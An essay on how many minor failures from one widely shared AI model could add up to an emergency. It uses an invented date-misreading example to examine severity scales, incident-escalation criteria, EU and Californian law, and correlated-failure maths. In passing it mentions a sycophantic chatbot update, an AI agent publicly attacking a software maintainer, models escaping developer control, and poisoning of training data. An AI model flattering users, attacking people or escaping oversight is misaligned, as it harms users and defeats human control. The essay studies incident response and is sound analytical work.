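# When many small harms from one AI model add up to an emergency

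## How one AI model can cause an emergency without a severe incident

Hospitals, banks, public offices and software firms increasingly run parts of their work on a few large AI models rented from the companies that make them. A fault in one of these models can appear in every service that uses it. Sometimes it causes a single dramatic failure, and governments and companies have started to write plans for that. It can also cause thousands of minor failures in places that have little else in common, none of them bad enough to trigger a plan. It is much less clear how anyone would connect these failures, or when, if ever, they add up to an emergency.

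The following example is invented and uses round numbers. One AI model handles 10 million routine tasks a day for 40 organisations, including pharmacies, banks, benefit offices and software firms. It makes about 1,000 errors a day. Then its maker releases an update that causes it to misread some dates, such as taking 4 March for 3 April. Errors rise to 5,000 a day. A pharmacy has a repeat prescription ready a month late. A bank makes a payment on the wrong day and the customer gets a penalty fee. A benefit office rejects a form that arrived on time. Each error costs somebody about €50 and takes up about an hour of their time, mostly on the phone.

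| | All 40 organisations | Average organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Errors per day before the update | 1,000 | 25 |
| Errors per day after the update | 5,000 | 125 |
| Extra errors after 30 days | 120,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra cost after 30 days | €6 million | €150,000 |
| Extra hours lost after 30 days | 120,000 | 3,000 |

No single error is serious. The model still gets 99.95% of its tasks right, down from 99.99%, so the fault looks minor. A manager at one of the 40 organisations faces about 100 extra errors a day in a quarter of a million tasks, and may not notice them. Together, the 40 organisations lose €6 million and 120,000 hours in a month, which is roughly a year's work for 70 full-time employees. Only someone looking at all 40 together would see this total.

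That is probably not an emergency yet. A company can fix it with a patch, refunds and an apology, and if a government declared an emergency over every software defect of this size, people would soon stop listening. RAND, the American research institute, expects AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes upwards, to become a baseline feature of the risks that businesses and governments face. If so, anyone who uses the technology will have to accept some small errors.

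If the fault stays in place for a year, the extra errors reach 1.46 million and cost €73 million, even if nothing dramatic happens. The average cost is €50 per error, but the effect differs from person to person. A bank customer may barely notice the loss, while someone waiting for a benefit payment may be short of food that week. A few of the 120,000 late prescriptions, payments and forms may also have caused serious harm that nobody has yet connected to the model.

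Some real events have partly fit this pattern. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made a chatbot flatter its users. People have also made large numbers of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The basic terms

The company that builds the model is the developer, and the 40 organisations that use it in their services are the deployers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in the EU AI Act, where a "provider" develops an AI system or places it on the market and a "deployer" uses it under its own authority. The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, because a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. So the example has one model and at least 40 systems, each with its own logs and help desk. The extra errors have a common cause, meaning one fault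 or property that produces failures in many places.

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. Many people start from the definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls a danger that has not yet caused harm a "hazard" rather than an incident.

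That definition sets no minimum size for a harm, so a €50 penalty fee arguably qualifies as harm to property. The OECD wording also covers "an event, circumstance or series of events", so the month of misread dates could count as 120,000 incidents or as one. The choice matters because most officials would treat 120,000 trivial incidents very differently from one incident costing €6 million.

*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a paper from the non-profit group The Future Society that came out of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, compares four other definitions with different thresholds. Among them, the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts alleged harms and near misses. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or an infringement of fundamental rights. California's law SB 53 covers "critical safety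 incidents", which are single episodes of severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A misread date could in principle go into the database, but it would fall under neither law, unless perhaps a court decided that a wrongly rejected benefit claim infringed a fundamental right.

A severity scale is a set of ordered levels for grading the harm of an incident, usually from negligible to catastrophic. The OECD's scale has three levels: AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster. Reporting duties and response plans typically apply only above the lowest levels of such a scale. A sub-threshold incident is one too minor on its own to require a report or a response, such as each misread date in the example.

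This kind of harm is easy to confuse with harm that exists only in aggregate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, reserves the label "systemic" for that second kind. Its coding rules put a wrong output that harms the person it concerns under the system's own "capability" instead. Each misread date is therefore a capability failure, because the customer charged the penalty fee loses €50 whether or not anyone else does. A coder working through the errors one by one could label all 120,000 correctly without recording that they had affected 40 organisations at once.

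### How far sectors rely on a few models

The 40 organisations are made up, but many real ones are in the same position. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that a small number of models underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Most of these models come from the United States and China, and together they affect billions of users. A fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it, and so to several sectors at once.

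The same breadth makes the fault hard to watch for. Developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to find out everything that a given model is doing, according to Bengio and colleagues, and repairing a model after release interrupts the services that depend on it. They add that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A loss of €50 each for 120,000 people is an example of diffuse harm.

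This is good evidence that the reliance exists and much weaker evidence about its size. "Billions of users" is a count of the people the models reach, and it doesn't show how many pharmacies in one country would start misreading dates on the same morning. That would depend on how many of them used the model for that job and how many took the update. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that finance and healthcare could be vulnerable to a fault in a single widely used model, and noted how little research there was on how to predict or mitigate such failures. Nobody has published the data on this reliance that would show whether the figure of 40 organisations is too low or too high.

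### Neither an outage nor a cascade

An outage is much easier to spot. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, a Microsoft figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. The people using them could see that something was wrong without any statistics. In the date example, every service keeps running and every answer looks normal, so nobody notices a wrong date until somebody turns up at the pharmacy. The Future Society's experts had such cases in mind when they warned that a faulty system on millions of devices can do widespread harm before anyone recognises what is happening.

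In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. For example, a bank's systems go down, a wholesaler cannot pay its suppliers, and pharmacies run out of stock. The date errors at the bank and the pharmacy instead both come directly from the model, so the bank would go on misreading dates even if every pharmacy closed. The harm also grows differently. A cascade can grow far out of proportion to the failure that started it, but Gomez and colleagues, discussing systems made up of many AI agents, describe failures of a shared dependency as scaling linearly, so twice as many users of the faulty part means about twice the harm.

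The difference matters for the remedy. People stop a cascade by cutting the links it travels along. Stock exchanges do something like this with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and The Future Society recommends similar automatic stops for AI systems. Cutting a link between the pharmacy and the bank would not stop either from misreading dates, and a rise in errors from 0.01% to 0.05% of tasks might well be too small to trigger an automatic stop. Withdrawing the update would fix the problem at all 40 organisations at once, if somebody knew the update was the cause.

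A real event could start as one kind of problem and turn into another. For example, if enough benefit payments are late, calls about them jam the helplines, and people with unrelated problems cannot get through either.

### Incident, emergency and crisis

In a May 2025 explainer on AI crises, Mai Lynn Miller Nguyen of The Future Society distinguished between AI incidents, emergencies and crises. Gomez and colleagues cite the explainer for that distinction and for Nguyen's proposal to make crisis preparedness an aim of AI governance. In a later paper on serious incidents, The Future Society treats the three as stages of escalation, in which incidents can grow into emergencies or into "severe, society-wide crises" if nobody contains them. Roughly, an incident is harm that has happened, an emergency needs urgent action beyond the usual routine, and a crisis disrupts society as a whole.

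In the date example, one penalty fee is an incident. The month as a whole would be an emergency if refunds, patches and ordinary regulators could not keep up with the harms. It would be a crisis if people across the country stopped getting their medicines and benefits and institutions began to fail. People who write response plans tend to picture an incident becoming an emergency by getting worse, but here the number of incidents grows without any single one getting worse.

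An emergency declaration is a formal decision that unlocks powers, money or coordination unavailable in normal times. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that authority concentrates for a while at such moments, and some officials and experts can get past the veto points that would otherwise slow them down. Decisions come fast when people accept that authority as legitimate, but the response fragments or stalls when they contest it. That is a reason to fear a false alarm as much as a missed one, because people will be less likely to believe a government that has already declared an emergency over a product defect. Chatham House also observes that crises speed up the use of existing procedures but rarely create new ones. The Future Society accordingly wants governments to set up emergency powers in advance, with explicit thresholds for activating them.

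Some of this planning has begun, mostly for catastrophes. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural and national disasters. An earthquake happens at a specific time and place, and everyone in the area knows about it. The date errors also began at a specific moment, when the update was released, but nobody outside the developer has any particular reason to look at that release.

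### What a response plan has to do

A plan for this kind of event has to cover how to link the reports, notice the rise, add up the harm, and decide whether the result is an emergency.

To link the reports, someone has to discover that a late prescription and a penalty fee come from the same fault. The Future Society points out that developers know how the model behaves while deployers see how it affects people, and that confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop each from looking at the other's data. The bank does not know that the pharmacy has a problem with dates, and it may not know that the pharmacy uses the same model.

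Noticing the rise means distinguishing 5,000 errors a day from the baseline of 1,000, the rate to expect when nothing new has gone wrong. Public records of AI incidents would be little help. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The misread dates would add 4,000 errors a day, about eleven times the 2025 total. Documented incidents and individual mistakes are different things, but the comparison gives an idea of how little of this kind of harm the records are designed to capture.

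Many small harms can go unnoticed partly because of how incidents are recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four steps: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and report it, and then a database has to pick up the report. Biases at these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one case in ten passes each step. Of 120,000 misread dates, 12 would reach a database, where they would be scattered over several sectors and would seem minor. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that its own records were also skewed towards acute and alarming events and away from harms that build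 up slowly.

Calculating the total financial harm takes little more than multiplication once someone has identified which incidents to count. Of the 150,000 errors in those 30 days, 30,000 would have happened without the update, so the total should exclude them. The same failure could also be counted twice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that one product can generate many incidents and that archives may record related events separately, so the number of reports is not the number of distinct failures. It is even harder to combine hours on the phone and missed medicines with penalty fees in a single total.

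The developer can withdraw the update without anyone declaring an emergency, and in most versions of the example that would be enough. A government has a reason to declare one only if the response requires something that the developer, the 40 deployers and the ordinary regulators cannot do between them. For instance, the government might have to suspend benefit deadlines nationwide or pay for pharmacies to check a month of prescriptions by hand.

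## How severity scales score incidents one at a time

Before a government can decide whether a month of misread dates is an emergency, somebody has to work out how bad it was. The usual tool is a severity scale, which people normally apply to one incident at a time. A misread date that costs a bank customer €50 gets the lowest grade, and so does each of the other 119,999.

### The five levels

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* is a public tool that sorts reports from the AI Incident Database by type and severity. It uses a list of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds measurable criteria. The tracker grades each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content, unequal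 treatment, violations of human or civil rights, damage to democratic norms, and loss of privacy.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set figures for five such levels for a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They adapted the figures from CSET and from Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, so the tracker's own cut-offs may differ somewhat. The table shows their bands for financial loss next to the date errors, treating a euro as a dollar.

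| Level | Financial loss | The date errors at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | One error (€50) |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | One organisation after 30 days (€150,000) |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | All 40 organisations after 30 days (€6 million) or a year (€73 million) |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | All 40 organisations after 500 days |
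| 5 Catastrophic | Over $100 billion | All 40 organisations after about 1,400 years |

The same fault can be rated negligible, minor or substantial, depending on how much of it the assessor can see. The scale doesn't require assessors to grade errors one at a time, and some of its other bands depend on how many people are affected. A privacy breach, for example, is Level 3 if it affects up to a million individuals and Level 4 if it affects more. But an assessor can count only what is in the report, and a pharmacy's report covers only that pharmacy.

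Some experts in the survey added harms together themselves. One judged AI-assisted financial scams to be catastrophic already because they cost more than $20 billion a year, enough to pass the study's $100 billion threshold over its five years. No single scam comes close to that amount. Adding up a whole category of crime makes sense in a survey about long-term risks, but nobody grades an incident report by the total for its category.

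The scale also has gaps. The 120,000 hours that people lost on the phone don't fit any of the ten types of harm, so they aren't counted unless somebody converts them into money. A loss of $50 billion has no level at all. Six experts who tried out the survey thought the original threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low compared with the other levels, so Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion and accepted the gap this left. They also warn that the same level may not mean the same thing for every type of harm. A worldwide lock-in of authoritarian rule is Level 5, like a million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer to 100 million deaths.

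### Taking the highest grade

Ten grades are awkward to act on, so somebody has to boil them down to one answer. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, do this by taking the worst one. Their paper is the full account of the work behind *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the later workshop version. Under their rule, an incident passes the severity test if it reaches Level 4 or 5 in any single category. If s1 to sn are the grades in the n categories, the overall score is

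S = max(s1, ..., sn)

and the incident passes if S is at least 4.

Suppose an assessor grades the whole month of date errors as one incident. The €6 million puts it at Level 3 for financial loss. If late prescriptions also sent a few people to hospital, the incident is also at Level 3 for physical harm, a level that covers 1 to 99 casualties. Thousands of wrongly rejected benefit claims might be Level 3 for rights violations. The highest grade is 3 whether the errors caused one of these kinds of harm or all three, so the extra harm does not change S.

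The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each grade by a weight and adds up the results:

W = w1s1 + ... + wnsn

With every weight set to 1 and the lowest grade in the other seven categories, the month scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 16. With the financial loss alone it would score 12, so the sum reflects the extra harm. But an event that killed more than a million people and did no other harm would score 5 + 9 = 14, which ranks it below a month of late prescriptions and penalty fees.

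Giving physical harm more than twice the weight of each other category would fix that ranking. But the month would still rank above the collapse of democracy worldwide, which is Level 5 in a category whose weight didn't change. Someone could adjust the weights again for that case, and then for the next one. The highest-grade rule avoids this problem because any number of 3s ranks below a single 5.

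### Adding up many incidents

The same choice comes up when somebody tries to combine 120,000 separate reports. Here are four ways to do it.

| Method | Result for 120,000 misread dates |
|---|---|
| Take the highest grade of any one error | Level 1 |
| Add the grades | 120,000 points, as many as 24,000 catastrophes |
| Add a typical cost for each grade | $120 million, which is Level 4 |
| Add the real losses, then grade the total | €6 million, which is Level 3 |

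The second method fails because it treats a Level 5 catastrophe as only five times as bad as a €50 fee. The third method instead takes its weights from the scale, where most bands are about 100 times higher than the one below. A typical Level 2 loss is about $100,000, so a typical Level 1 loss should be about $1,000. But the real loss per error was €50, so this method makes the total 20 times too high and would push a software defect over the severity threshold. Only the fourth method gets the cost right, because it adds up the money before converting it to a level.

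*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) explains that severity grades are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. Level 4 is worse than Level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The problem appears in the paper's data, which cover 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were graded 1 and only ten were graded 5. Adding up these grades gives 1,166 points for the negligible cases and 50 for the catastrophic ones.

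Giudici and colleagues avoid the bad arithmetic by counting the incidents at each severity level and measuring how unevenly they are spread. This suits the data, but it does not measure the amount of harm. Environmental harm ranked highest on their main indices, apparently because nearly all of its grades are at the bottom of the scale. They note that a high value does not mean more severe harm or more people affected. A reader would therefore learn very little from the indices about how much damage the date errors did.

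Weighting incidents by severity also doesn't help much when nearly all of them are minor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a severity-weighted sum to incidents involving self-driving cars. About 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, so the weights did little to distinguish them.

Gomez and colleagues do have a formula that adds before grading, but it is in a footnote. They write the overall damage as

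I = (C × N × D) + Cr

where C is the cost for each person or organisation affected, N is the number affected, D is the share of the harm that nobody can undo, and Cr is the cost of getting to a new normal. For the date errors, C is €50 and N is 120,000. If nobody gets a refund, D is 1 and the first part comes to €6 million. If everybody does, D is 0 and only Cr is left. This would be a sensible way to size up the month, but they offer it as background for regulators. The only part they use when an incident first comes in is a worst-case guess at D, so the number of people affected drops out of the calculation.

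### What the laws count

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". At €200,000 a day, the date errors would take nearly 14 years to cost more than $1 billion.

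Even if the faulty update counted as a single incident, however many people it affected, California's law would also require the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Misreading 4 March as 3 April is none of these. The legislators were plainly thinking about disasters, and they left ordinary defects to other laws.

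Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of ..." that leads to one of the harms it lists. Gomez and colleagues read this as a definition of single events, and write that the binding text has no provision for treating a pattern of minor incidents as a serious one.

A malfunction can last for a month. If the faulty date-reading counts as one malfunction, its cost is the cost of the whole month, and somebody could argue that this is serious harm to property. That argument is weaker because the Act's test applies to the AI system rather than the model. The example has 40 AI systems, so each provider might see only its own €150,000.

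The other reason is a clause that their account of the Act leaves out. The two-day reporting deadline in Article 73(3) applies to a "widespread infringement" as well as to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which they describe as its only trigger. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement in two ways. One is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based. The other is a breach committed by the same operator in at least three member states at once, with common features such as the same unlawful practice.

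This definition does add up small harms. It closely follows a 2017 EU regulation on consumer protection, which helps national authorities act together when, for example, a trader overcharges customers in several countries. Each customer may lose very little, but the case matters because the same thing is happening to many people in several places.

The clause might still cover few of the date errors. Somebody would first have to show that misreading a date broke a law protecting individuals, which seems plausible for a wrongly rejected benefit claim and doubtful for a late repeat prescription. The reporting duty in Article 73 also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. And the clause depends on how many countries are affected, so 120,000 errors in one member state would not qualify, while far fewer spread over three might.

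The Act doesn't make clear whether a widespread infringement needs a report of its own. Article 73(1) requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 73(3) sets a faster deadline for the same report. On a strict reading, a widespread infringement could only speed up a report that the provider already had to make. But the text refers to "a widespread infringement or a serious incident", which suggests that either one is enough to require a report. The safest conclusion is that the Act recognises harm spread across many people but doesn't set a total at which anyone must act.

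DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, goes further by requiring firms to combine related incidents before judging how serious they are.

### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria like these would catch the right events. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, arranged them in a flowchart, and applied it to ten cases.

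An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the system is in scope. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model, and a system that its developer can no longer control. For everything else, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern and, if it does, treats the whole pattern as one incident. The assessor then applies the severity test. An incident that fails this test can still escalate if the harm crosses borders, or if permanent damage in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses, which lead to an alert.

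| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Escalate | Harm in several countries |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Harm in several countries |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Could be severe at scale |
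| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Reported use of AI targeting by the Israeli military | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI flagged the attacker's chats but did not cause the attack |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm |
| Russian effort to poison AI training data | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm |

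Five cases escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for events with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as the espionage campaign.

The Grok images and the psychological harm are the cases most similar to the date errors. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour for thousands of users who had not coordinated. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These harms are far worse than a late prescription, but they also consist of a very large number of separate events, most of which would not set off a response alone.

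According to the discussion of the results, both cases reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. The rule could not combine the Level 3 scores, so neither case passed the severity test. Both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity test is "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm.

Other parts of the paper contradict this account. According to a passage a few paragraphs earlier in the same discussion, the Grok case passed the severity test once the images were taken together. A later passage rates the images Level 4 to 5 in aggregate, while the appendix rates them 3. The appendix also rates the psychological harm 4, which would have been enough to pass the severity test, but attributes the escalation to cross-border spread.

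These inconsistencies matter because the threshold lies between Levels 3 and 4. If one research team with plenty of time can put the same event on both sides of it, an official with an hour to decide will probably be no more consistent. Part of the problem is that the scale's figures suit deaths and financial losses, but no one has agreed how many distressed people make a Level 4.

The border test has the opposite weakness because it sets no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the flowchart escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries. A €50 penalty fee in France and another in Belgium, both from the same misread date, would be enough to call for an international response. Yet if all 40 organisations were in one country, the flowchart would discard the whole €6 million. In practice an assessor would surely use some common sense, but written criteria are meant to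 reduce reliance on it.

The ten cases provide limited evidence about the criteria. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the cases and scored them, and no outside panel had decided beforehand which cases should escalate. They chose the cases partly to find weak spots, so the results are a poor guide to how often the criteria would fail in general. Two of the cases also overlap, because the poisoning of training data was part of the Russian influence campaign. The scorers discarded the military case under an exclusion that, according to the description of the criteria, the framework does not have.

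More importantly for the date errors, none of the ten was an ordinary product defect. So although the test could show that the criteria miss some serious patterns, it couldn't measure how often they would wrongly classify a routine bug as an international incident. That would require testing them on a batch of routine bugs.

### The case for scoring one at a time

The best reason to grade incidents one at a time is that adding harms together makes it too easy for many trivial ones to outweigh a terrible one. Governments often value a life at several million euros when weighing the costs and benefits of a policy. By that measure, enough €50 losses in a month would be about as bad as a death. Most people would not accept that, and they would be right to distrust a system that sent the same emergency team to both.

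Grading incidents one at a time is also quick. A pharmacist can grade a late prescription without knowing anything about the bank, and an assessor who finds one Level 4 harm can stop there. Using the highest grade also makes it hard for duplicate reports to inflate the score. If five people report the same error, a sum of the grades grows fivefold, but the highest grade stays the same. This matters because incident archives contain many overlapping reports.

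A compromise is to add up small harms but cap the level they can reach. Minor financial losses, for example, might add up to Level 3 but no higher. The date errors would reach Level 3 after five days, when the total passed €1 million, and stay there. Without the cap, they would reach Level 4, the same level as mass casualties, after 500 days, so the cap seems about right for penalty fees.

It is less convincing for people who had little money, because a cap on money counts every €50 loss the same. The scale already has this problem. In the Grok case, the research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the recovered material showed minors in sexual activity, but the severity score would have been the same if every victim had been an adult. Gomez and colleagues recommend raising the grade when an incident affects children or other vulnerable people. An assessor could do the same for benefit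 claimants if someone recorded who they were.

The worry about trading money for lives also applies to the current scale. Level 3 covers both a single casualty and a loss of $1 million, so anyone who uses the scale already treats 20,000 penalty fees as comparable to one person getting hurt, at least when deciding what to do next. They don't have to consider the two equally important, because a severity grade mainly determines who should look at a problem and how soon.

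Even someone who refuses to add up small harms should accept that a large number of apparently minor errors is evidence that some of them were not minor. Suppose that 40,000 of the 120,000 errors were late prescriptions, and that one late prescription in 10,000 puts somebody in hospital. That would mean four people in hospital by the end of the month, probably in different towns, with doctors who had no reason to suspect a misread date. Grading the reports one at a time would correctly place nearly all of the 40,000 at Level 1, but it would also place the four hospital cases there until somebody asked why the tablets had come late.

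## Why failures of a shared model arrive together

A shared model can make the same amount of harm much harder to cope with because its failures can happen all at once. In the date example, the late prescriptions all began on the same day because one update reached every pharmacy at the same time. If each pharmacy had used its own software, similar mistakes might have done just as much harm over several years, and staff could have dealt with them as they came up.

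### The same average with much worse days

Suppose people use a model 10,000 times a day, and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The expected number of failures is the number of uses, n, times the probability of failure, p, which gives 10 a day. This holds whether or not the failures are independent.

A link between the failures changes how much the number varies from day to day. The usual measure is the variance. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical day is from the average. If every pair of uses has the same correlation r, then

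variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

When r is 0, one failure doesn't change the chance that another use will fail. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so most days have between 7 and 13 failures. Raising r to 0.01 increases the term in square brackets from 1 to about 101 and the standard deviation to about 32.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, and for any two uses it nearly is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two systems with error rates p1 and p2 both fail:

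p1p2 + r√[p1(1 − p1)]√[p2(1 − p2)]

If two uses of a model each have an error rate of 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises the chance that both fail from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 uses, so the expected number of pairs that fail together rises from about 50 to about 550.

The number of failures can't drop below zero, so most of the extra variation has to come from very bad days. For example, there might be ten days with no failures and then one with 110. The average is still 10 a day, and the standard deviation is about 32.

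Suppose a helpline has enough staff to handle 20 failures a day, twice the average. If failures are independent, more than 20 will occur on about one day in 600. In the pattern with one bad day in 11, the helpline gets 90 more callers than it can handle on each bad day and none on the other days. Anyone who planned for independent failures would hire far too few people for the bad days, even with an accurate estimate of the average.

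The effect also grows with the number of uses. The model in the date example handles 10 million tasks a day and normally makes about 1,000 errors. If those errors were independent, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about 32. A correlation of 0.0001 would raise it to about 1,000.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, especially in the nuclear industry. A plant may have several identical pressure sensors so that it can survive the failure of one, but the spares are little use if somebody has miscalibrated them all in the same way. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, describe what is perhaps the most common way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts:

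λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one unit alone. The second covers common-cause failures, which the model assumes affect every unit at once. So β is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause.

*Common Cause Failures* (2005), course notes that apply the method to data centres, gives an example with ten units, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01 to the power of 10, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If β is 1%, the chance is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. On the same assumptions, the chance that both units fail in a two-unit system is about 2 in 10,000, so adding eight more units only halves the risk.

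When failures are rare, β nearly equals the correlation r. Setting β to 0.01 for the 10,000 daily uses therefore gives about the same standard deviation as before, but a bad day looks completely different.

| Pattern | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | About 10 | – | – | 3.2 |
| Frequent bad days | 0 | 110 | 1 in 11 | 32 |
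| Rare bad days | 9 | About 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 32 |
| Beta-factor model | About 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 32 |

All four patterns average 10 failures a day, and the last three have nearly the same correlation. A planner who knew the average and the correlation exactly still wouldn't know whether to prepare for 110 failures or 10,000.

It is also hard to choose β for an AI model. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the type of equipment. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) adapts a similar checklist for software in nuclear control systems and allows β to go as high as 99.9%, because identical copies of a program contain identical defects. Its scores had to come from expert judgement because there was so little data on software failures. In the date example, the update causes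 4,000 of the 5,000 daily errors, so β would be 80%.

The update in the example spoils only 4,000 of 10 million tasks, which fits badly with the assumption that everything fails at once. Shorthill and colleagues explain that a program fails when something in its operating conditions triggers a hidden defect, so copies that run under different conditions may not all fail together. Here the trigger is a date written in numbers, such as 4/3. A bank that always writes out the month could run the faulty update without trouble.

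Failures bunch together in time only when the defect or its trigger arrives everywhere at once. An update introduces a defect this way, and a leap day or a new government form could trigger a defect, even one that had been in the model for years. The baseline of 1,000 already includes mistakes the model has always made on everyday input.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The worry about AI goes back to work on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of near-identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock like a disease.

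Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently, and might have picked out a strong one whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

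So sharing can also make the average worse. The variance formula leaves this out because it holds p fixed. But this result depends on the firms competing for the same people. A bank that reads a date correctly takes nothing away from a pharmacy, so we have no reason to expect the same effect in the date example. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the total loss in a related mathematical model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there, but left the question open for other models.

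In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at whether different systems fail the same people. They divided the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 1%, the ratio is 10.

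Researchers first trained models to predict things like credit risk, employment and health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records, while others learned from separate samples of the same data. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often. Error rates were almost identical with or without sharing, so checking only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The overlap in failures was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups could miss it too.

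The results for shared foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on, were mixed. In a test on photographs of celebrities, failures overlapped less among systems built on a shared model than among systems trained from scratch. Among the systems that used a shared model, for both images and text, failures overlapped most when developers left that model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. An organisation that rents a model and changes only its instructions is probably closer to that case, though Bommasani and colleagues did not test such systems.

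This matters for the date example because €50 is an average. If some people's dates are more likely to be misread, perhaps because they fill in forms by hand, one person could get a late prescription, a penalty fee and a rejected benefit claim in the same month.

### How often different models make the same mistake

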